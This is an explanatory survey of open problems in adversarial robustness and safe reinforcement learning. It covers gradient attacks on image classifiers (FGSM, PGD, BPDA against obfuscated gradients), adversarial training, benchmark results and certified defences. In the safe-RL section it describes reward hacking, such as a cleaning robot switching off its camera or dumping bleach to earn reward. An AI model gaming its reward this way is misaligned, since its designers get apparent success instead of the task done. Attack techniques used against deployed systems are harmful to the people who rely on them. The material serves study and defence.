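# Open problems in adversarial robustness and safe reinforcement learning

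## The two problems and the ideas needed to follow them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct outputs when someone is trying to make it fail. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to stop agents that learn by trial and error from doing damage, either while they learn or while they pursue the goal their designers gave them. Researchers have worked on both problems for over a decade without finding a general solution to either. *AI Forge*, a 2026 research agenda from DARPA, the US military's research agency, includes both. Adversarial robustness is one of its three main areas, and another, AI control, covers reward functions that fail to capture what people wanted.

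The standard example of the first problem is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network built at Google, labelled correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then changed its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the network labelled the new image a gibbon with high confidence. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), prints the difference between the two images, amplified to make it visible.

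An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates the second problem. It comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. The robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If it earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. This would happen because its designer left the vase out of the reward, not because someone attacked the robot or one of its parts was faulty.

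### Fooling a classifier

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a label. A neural network does this by computing a score for each possible label, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how wrong the network is. It is small when the network gives high probability to the correct label y and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training computes this gradient on labelled examples, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

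An attacker can run the same calculation the other way. Hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels: for each pixel value, it gives the direction of change that makes the network more wrong. The attacker's problem is then to find

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on how large that change may be. Other measures of size are also common, such as the straight-line distance between the original and altered lists of pixel values. If the network mislabels x + δ, the altered image is an adversarial example.

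Goodfellow and colleagues solved the problem approximately in one step, with the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Every pixel value moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for why such small changes can fool a model is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the average size of a weight is m. If an attacker moves every value by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 the score rises by about 1,054 times m. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel, and if the weights are roughly equal in size the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about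 2.7 times m. The attack therefore shifts the score nearly four hundred times as much as the noise, even though both change each value by the same amount. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but engineers build them largely out of nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes them vulnerable to the same attack.

Their experiments support this. A simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered with ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink. People can still read digits altered by that much. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Linearity may be only part of the explanation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025),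 a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, mentions another possibility, that models rely on features of images that do not match anything in human perception.

The phenomenon is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently used gradients to search for such inputs. Szegedy's group showed that this worked on deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They also found that one altered image often fools several networks, even ones with different designs and training data. An attacker can therefore create the image using their own model and use it against someone else's.

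### Worst cases and threat models

Machine-learning tests usually measure average-case performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each input within the budget. The model that separates 3s from 7s has a clean accuracy of 98.4% and a robust accuracy of 1%. More testing on ordinary digits would not have revealed this gap.

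Random testing is generally a poor way to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an adversary searches for one directly. Worst-case analysis is therefore useful even where no attacker exists, because if a determined search cannot make a system misbehave, chance probably will not either. However, robustness to random noise does not imply robustness to attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on images with random noise of size ε, its error rate under attack was still 86.2%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the attacks themselves, did far better.

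In symbols, average-case performance is the expected loss E[L(f(x), y)] over the inputs a model meets. The worst-case version puts the attacker inside the expectation:

E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ within the budget

Researchers can estimate the average by testing a few hundred or a few thousand inputs. The maximum is usually impossible to compute exactly for a deep network, so they run the best attack they have and report what it found. Because a better attack may find more, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. This is the main reason claims of robustness have so often failed.

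Such a claim also needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any error or one particular error. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to label a malicious file as harmless, not the reverse. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have the model's weights and design, to black-box, where they can at most query it and read its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. An attack built with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. *Towards Safe World Models*, a 2026 survey of systems that predict and plan, classes a test of one fixed alteration against one fixed defence as non-adaptive and rejects any conclusion from it about attackers who know the defence.

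The budget ε is the most artificial part. Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes invisible. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing any gradients. Carlini and colleagues concede that resistance to tiny pixel changes does not imply resistance to realistic attacks, but they think a model that fails the easy, well-defined test will almost certainly fail the harder ones. This seems a fair reason to use ε in research, but a weak basis for calling any product secure.

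### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, chooses an action aₜ, receives a numerical reward rₜ₊₁, and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects them. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

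The agent's aim is a high total of reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Under the best possible policy, Q(s,a) equals the expected next reward plus γ times the highest Q available in the next state. Many learning methods start with poor guesses for Q and correct them until they roughly satisfy this equation. An agent with the right values can act well without planning ahead, by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

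In the vase example, suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when the box arrives and 0 at every other step, with γ = 0.9. The straight route takes five steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes seven. Setting off straight ahead has a Q of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and setting off around the vase has a Q of 0.9⁶, about 0.53, so the robot goes straight ahead. If the designer subtracts 1 for a broken vase, and the vase would fall on the third step, the Q for setting off straight ahead drops to about −0.15 and the robot takes the detour.

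### Three sources of harm

That repair works only if the designer thought of the vase. The robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such disruption in advance. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else no value, so the agent will accept a lot of damage for a tiny gain on the task. Such damage is called a side effect. One general remedy, the impact penalty, reduces the agent's reward for any change it makes to the world.

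An agent can also cause harm while it is learning, and the problem of avoiding this is called safe exploration. An agent cannot know the value of an action that it has never tried and has no information about, so common methods have it act at random some of the time, or assume that untried actions are good until experience shows otherwise. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet to see what happens. A bad action in a video game may lose a few points, but a real robot helicopter can crash. Engineers can guard against this with a fixed rule that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work well where the dangers are few and known beforehand, but an agent running a power grid faces many dangers, and engineers are unlikely to foresee them all.

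An agent can also game its reward, which researchers call reward hacking. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can shut off its camera. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because more bleach used to mean cleaner floors, it can pour the bleach down the drain. In both cases the robot earns its reward without cleaning the office, unlike in the vase example, where the box still reaches the other side of the room. Reward hacking does not require a sophisticated agent. Amodei and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce a circuit that kept time but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

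Better learning helps with only one of the three problems, so they are worth keeping apart. A robot that already knew that wet mops and electricity are dangerous together would not need to experiment. Perfect knowledge would not give it a reason to avoid breaking the vase, and would make the camera trick easier to find. The 2016 agenda lists two further problems, how to supervise an agent when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort and how to make it behave sensibly in unfamiliar surroundings. Both make the other three harder.

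### What joins the two problems

In both halves of the subject, a search process finds weak points in an imperfect model or specification. Adversarial examples come from an attacker finding weak points in a classifier, while side effects and reward hacking come from the agent's own training finding weak points in the reward. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a learning system has, in a sense, an "adversarial relationship with its reward function". The comparison becomes literal when the reward comes from a neural network trained to predict human approval, because that network has adversarial examples of its own and training pushes the agent towards them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes this point and adds that the "adversary" may simply be the standard training algorithm. Accidents during exploration fit the pattern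 less well, since a robot with a wet mop is unaware of the danger and isn't exploiting a weak point.

Researchers disagree about whether these weaknesses will disappear as systems become more capable. Greater capability often helps. For example, image classifiers first trained on large general datasets resist attacks better. But FAR.AI's essay cited a decade of modest progress and evidence that making models more robust reduces their accuracy, which would make the most capable system of any period likely to be vulnerable. The essay gave a 20% chance that the problem will be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved. It counted the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These estimates were subjective guesses, and most of the evidence from language-model agents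 came after the essay.

Each of the ten cases that follow isolates one unsolved problem and has measured results. In the first five, which range from small image classifiers to language-model agents that read hostile web pages, the searcher is an attacker. The other five concern what agents do while learning or carrying out a task. The figures from these cases do not belong on a single scale. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, warns that success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or attackers' objectives, so a 5% attack success rate against one defence may be more serious than 50% against another.

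## Image classifiers on CIFAR-10: adversarial training and its limits

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers train networks on 50,000 of the images and test them on the other 10,000. Classifying unaltered images is close to solved, with a best accuracy of 99.5%.

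The robustness test uses the same 10,000 images. Each has 3,072 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. An attacker who has the network's weights may raise or lower every number by up to 8/255 of its range, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use. People usually don't notice the change. An ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% has a robust accuracy of zero, and the best defended networks reach just under 74%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) call CIFAR-10 a "toy" dataset and find the lack of a strong defence worrying, because if nobody can protect a classifier of such small images, protecting much larger models may be impractical or impossible.

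### Training on attacks

The main defence, adversarial training, takes the worst-case loss from the previous section and looks for the weights θ that make it as small as possible:

min over θ of E[ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

For each batch of training images, the program first alters the images to raise the current network's loss (the inner maximum), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images (the outer minimum). The adjusted network has somewhat different weak points, so the next batch needs new attacks.

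The fast gradient sign method approximates the inner maximum in one step, on the assumption that the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues established as the standard method in 2018, takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δₜ = proj( δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y)) )

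Here α is the step size, and "proj" (projection) moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. The starting point δ₀ is random. Bartoldson and colleagues train with ten steps of 2/255 each.

A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 123 and its gradient is positive, meaning that a redder pixel increases the network's error. The first two steps take it to 125 and 127. The third would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. By then the other 3,071 values have also changed, which may change the sign of this value's gradient. If the gradient turns negative at the fourth step and stays negative, the remaining seven steps bring the value down to 114, whereas the one-step method would have left it at 128.

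Each step of the attack needs its own gradient calculation, so a ten-step attack makes every round of training take about nine times as much computation. The designer also has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. A common choice is the TRADES loss of 2019, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty, multiplied by a constant β, for any difference between the network's predictions on the unaltered and attacked images. A larger β puts more weight on robustness.

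### Broken defences and a common test

Adversarial training is slow, so many researchers proposed faster defences. Many of these failed as soon as someone who knew how they worked attacked them. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described a common fault, which they called obfuscated gradients. Part of the defence makes the gradient zero or misleading, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but replaces the troublesome part with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients.

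Researchers who proposed defences then began testing them with adaptive attacks, but this helped less than one might expect. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences whose designers had already tested them this way. Much the same has since happened with defences for language models.

Also in 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one looks for the nearest point at which the predicted label changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every entry, and its organizers invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. It lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Both figures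 are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, unlike the guarantee that comes with a certified radius.

The lowest entries on the leaderboard are early defences that failed. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, two of them published at major conferences, have clean accuracies of about 89% to 94% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. A fifth, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes. Its robust accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.4% when two of the same attacks were run with more restarts. An adaptive attack on another network with the same defence reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

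On the rest of the leaderboard, adversarial training has improved steadily. Madry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Better loss functions raised the accuracy of networks of the same design to 53.08% in 2019 and 57.09% by 2024. Most of the further gains came from data. The method that reached 57.09% reaches 67.73% with a slightly smaller network when it also trains on 20 million synthetic images from image generators. Theory gives some reason to expect this, since Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a simple mathematical model, learning robust classification takes more examples than learning ordinary classification.

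Adaptive attacks still take skilled work, though perhaps not for much longer. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., 2025) tested how well language-model agents could break defences against adversarial examples. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of real defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Newer models would probably do better.

### The current record

The highest accuracy under AutoAttack on the leaderboard is 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. *MeanSparse* (2024), by Sajjad Amini and colleagues, achieved this by modifying a network that had already had adversarial training. The method adds an operation after the network's activation functions, which set how strongly each internal feature responds. This operation removes small deviations of a feature from its average. It reduces accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, but greatly weakens adversarial changes,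 which often produce many such deviations.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists this network as the most robust, but the figure it gives is out of date. The added operation has zero gradient wherever it removes a deviation, so gradient-based attacks get no signal there. PGD attacks that used BPDA to get around this reduced robust accuracy to 73.10%. Amini and colleagues had started from a network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, which has a higher robust accuracy of 73.71%. The Bartoldson network now leads the leaderboard, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

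The same thing happened to the other MeanSparse entry for CIFAR-10, to one RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and to an earlier add-on that used a neural differential equation.

| Add-on and starting network | Starting network alone | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
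| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural differential equation on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the add-on seemed to help by one to five points but turned out to be slightly worse than using no add-on. AutoAttack is a good filter for networks whose only defense is adversarial training, but it is much less reliable for networks with a part that interferes with gradients.

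The newer *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) claims 76.4% robust and 91.9% clean accuracy. It keeps Bartoldson and colleagues' network but replaces the last step, which usually multiplies the network's internal features by a set of weights for each class. Wang's version measures how far the features lie from a typical example of each class, and it builds those typical examples partly from the other images in the batch. An image's label can therefore depend on which images are classified with it.

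Wang acknowledges that this design obfuscates gradients and tries to compensate by attacking it with Square Attack and through two smoother stand-in networks, which is more than many earlier defenders did. But the same procedure measured 74.1% robust accuracy for the unmodified network, slightly above the leaderboard's 73.71%, so it seems to be a little weaker than AutoAttack on that network. Until someone else has attacked the new design, 73.71% is the safer figure to quote for the state of the art.

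### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an undefended network would have scored. Bunzel supplied the missing scores for 186 networks from RobustBench, in four tests. ImageNet, the largest of the datasets, has a thousand classes and much larger photographs.

| Test | Networks | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy against best ordinary network | Clean accuracy against ordinary network of similar design |
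|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | −12.01 points | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance up to 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | −7.71 points | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | −29.47 points | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | −17.88 points | −8.52 points |

Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the gap also includes any advantage the ordinary network has in design. Comparing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design is fairer but less precise, because Bunzel could find an exact match for only 90 of the networks and used a related design for most of the rest.

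The accuracy lost to adversarial training depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. On unaltered images, the leading robust CIFAR-10 network is 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network, but only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network on RobustBench. However, it is much larger than the RobustBench network and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, which would presumably have helped an ordinary network too. The true loss is probably somewhere between the two figures. Even a few points can matter in practice. The leading robust network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 unaltered images, while the best ordinary network misclassifies 50.

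Designers can give up some robustness for higher accuracy on unaltered images. One RobustBench entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about 1.5 points higher than the leader's, and its robust accuracy is almost 6 points lower. The better choice depends on how often the system will be attacked, which no benchmark can determine.

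### How far scale can go

If synthetic data and larger networks have brought robust accuracy this far, more of both might finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this idea by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data. They trained eight networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights. Seven image generators of varying quality supplied the training data, in sets of 5 million to 100 million images. The main formula was

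L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images match real ones, and the fitted formula correctly predicted results for two generators that they had left out of the fit.

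The formulas implied that the previous best model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same amount of compute, beat it by about one point. Using more compute produced the current best model.

The long-range prediction is that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. The leading network took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates about a billionfold beyond the data. It also assumes one family of networks and the present way of training them, so I would not rely on the exact exponent. But scaling up today's method would still be an impractical way to solve the problem even if the estimate were off by several orders of magnitude.

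To find out what made up the remaining 10%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images their best network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label them. The people averaged about 64%, about 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would also correctly label every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

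In many of the images that people mislabelled, the attack had changed what the picture showed, so that a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. The figure of a tenth often quoted from this study is the human error rate, which includes some images that people find hard even before an attack. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the picture now seemed to show something else.

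A score of 100% on this benchmark is therefore the wrong goal, because a network could reach it only by labeling some images as horses when people no longer see a horse. But these invalid images explain only part of the shortfall, and the leading network's other 1,902 errors are real mistakes. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

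The human figures are tentative because they come from only three raters, all of whom worked on the study. The attacks were also aimed at a network, and attacks aimed at human vision might have fooled the raters more often. The share of invalid images may grow as networks improve, because earlier experiments found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the test or designing attacks that must preserve the label.

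Other kinds of attack leave the label much clearer. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on visible changes such as coloured geometric masks, image corruptions and shifts in artistic style. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every tested strength of the mask attack. Across the models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 points lower, and a tenfold increase in weights with a rate about 13 points lower. These attacks do not search for each network's weak points, so the results are little evidence of how scale affects the 8/255 test. They suggest that scale helps on more natural kinds of change, and that data quality also matters, since some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on far more images.

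### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to local linearity, meaning that networks behave almost like weighted sums, so many tiny changes add up. This accounts well for the success of one-step attacks. But if it were the full explanation, one large step would work as well as ten small ones, and PGD, which takes many small steps, is clearly the stronger attack. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued in 2016 that the boundary between two classes can instead tilt so that it runs very close to the images, in directions in which real images hardly vary.

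Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on features that are predictive but fragile. These patterns help to tell cats from dogs, for example, but people cannot see them and a small change to the image can reverse them. In their best-known experiment, they altered images until a network gave them a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network did well on ordinary test images, so it must have learned something useful from the alterations. The proposal also offers a reason for the accuracy trade-off, since a network that has to ignore fragile features loses the information in them.

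A third group of explanations starts from high-dimensional geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small region of errors can lie close to most points, so a classifier that makes any mistakes may have one near almost every image. Researchers have proved several versions of this claim for idealized data. But every network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard takes 3,072 numbers as input, and their robust accuracies range from 0% to almost 74%. The number of input dimensions may help limit the highest achievable robust accuracy, but it cannot explain the differences between these networks.

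### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation that varies between networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence. They hypothesize that this set extends in so many directions that every image, whatever it shows, is close to an image in the set.

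To sample the set, they start from random noise and change it step by step to raise the network's confidence in "cat", stopping once it passes 90%. They then estimate the number of dimensions in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples' variation is spread over different directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance in one direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.22, because almost all the variation lies along one line. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in a space of many dimensions. This method needs an enormous number of samples when the dimension is high, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

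The participation ratio is about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, out of a possible 3,072, and about 10 for natural images. The nearest-neighbour estimates are at least 500 and about 20. The headline comparison of 3,060 with 20 therefore mixes the two methods. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network accepts as cats exponentially many images that no person would, which is called "exponential misalignment". Most of the samples look like pure noise. The result is similar for an ordinary ImageNet network, at over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions against about 20.

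The gap is real, but the two numbers are not quite comparable. The network's number covers every image the network would accept. The human number covers only natural photographs, although people also recognize cats in drawings, grainy pictures and photographs with every pixel slightly altered. Including those images would raise the human number, perhaps by a lot.

The study's main evidence is a comparison of 18 networks with different robust accuracies. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its perceptual manifold and the farther that manifold was from random noise. For the most robust networks, the manifold's participation ratio was about 250, still far above that of natural images. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios of roughly 80 to 140, the samples began to look like recognizable dogs, deer and horses. Robust ImageNet networks showed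 the same trend.

These are correlations, and the sampling method may produce part of them. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio starts close to the maximum. A fragile network confidently classifies noise as a cat after a tiny change, so the finished samples are still almost entirely noise. In a robust network, samples have to change more and acquire some common structure on the way, which lowers the ratio. A high measured dimension may therefore be partly a symptom of fragility. The fixed 90% threshold adds to the problem. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about real test images, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident, so a sample has to be more extreme than an actual photograph to reach the threshold in a robust network.

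The claim that high-dimensional perceptual manifolds make networks fragile, and that nobody can make networks robust without lowering that dimension, rests on a toy model. The model treats the manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, the total falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 moves the image by a squared distance of only about 3. The model therefore shows that a higher-dimensional manifold is closer to a random point, but not that an attack of this size can reach it.

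One of the 18 networks also fits poorly with a strict version of the claim, because it has a robust accuracy of 43.21% but its participation ratio for frogs is still 3,016, almost the same as for an undefended network. A direct test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional perceptual manifolds, without showing it any attacks, and then attack it. Salvatore and colleagues believe that other training methods could lower the dimension, but they only measured existing networks.

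## Randomized smoothing: proofs that a classifier cannot be fooled

The leading CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy of 73.71% is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. Under the usual perturbation limit, each of an image's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels. This allows up to about 10^3,780 images, and an attack tries only a tiny fraction of them.

A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change to a given image within a certain distance, called the certified radius, alters the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy at that radius.

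### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for networks of any size. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first used it as a provable defence, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius it can guarantee. The method starts with any base classifier f. To label an image x, it adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. This procedure defines a new classifier, g.

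Suppose f gives the winning label to noisy copies of x with probability p, where p is above one half. Then g gives that same label to every image closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

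The guarantee holds because an attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote cannot change much. To find the largest possible change, Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that would lose the most votes. This classifier must label a fraction p of the copies around x correctly, so in the worst case all its errors lie as far as possible in the direction of δ, where the move adds the most copies. The boundary between right and wrong answers is then flat and perpendicular to δ.

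A fraction p of the copies lies on the near side of this wall, so the wall is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, the share on the near side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half until the image reaches the wall. The distance to the wall is therefore the certified radius. Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the flat-wall classifier fails just beyond R.

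With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. If only one value changes, the certificate covers a change of up to 163 of its 255 steps. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε moves the image by ε√3072, or 55.4ε, so the certificate covers such a change only up to about 2.9/255. Covering changes of 8/255, the standard limit, requires a radius of 1.74, and at this noise level p would have to be about 0.99975.

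### How many copies a certificate needs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate label and 100,000 new ones to count how often f returned it. From this count they calculated a lower bound on p that had at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound was not above one half, the procedure abstained. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, and up to ten faulty certificates across 10,000 test images would be unsurprising.

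The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 this works out as follows:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius | Same radius spread over every CIFAR-10 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 3.5/255 |
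| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 5.7/255 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 | 7.4/255 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 | 8.8/255 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 | 10.0/255 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the largest certifiable radius than the one before. With 100,000 copies, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. Researchers still use the same formula. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies it to CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, which caps the radius at 0.80.

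Labelling an image without certifying it takes much less computation. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can exploit these abstentions, because a change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains. The certificate therefore rules out a wrong label but not an abstention.

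### Classifiers that can read noisy images

The theorem assumes nothing about f, but p will be high only if f can recognize very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, as their ImageNet results show:

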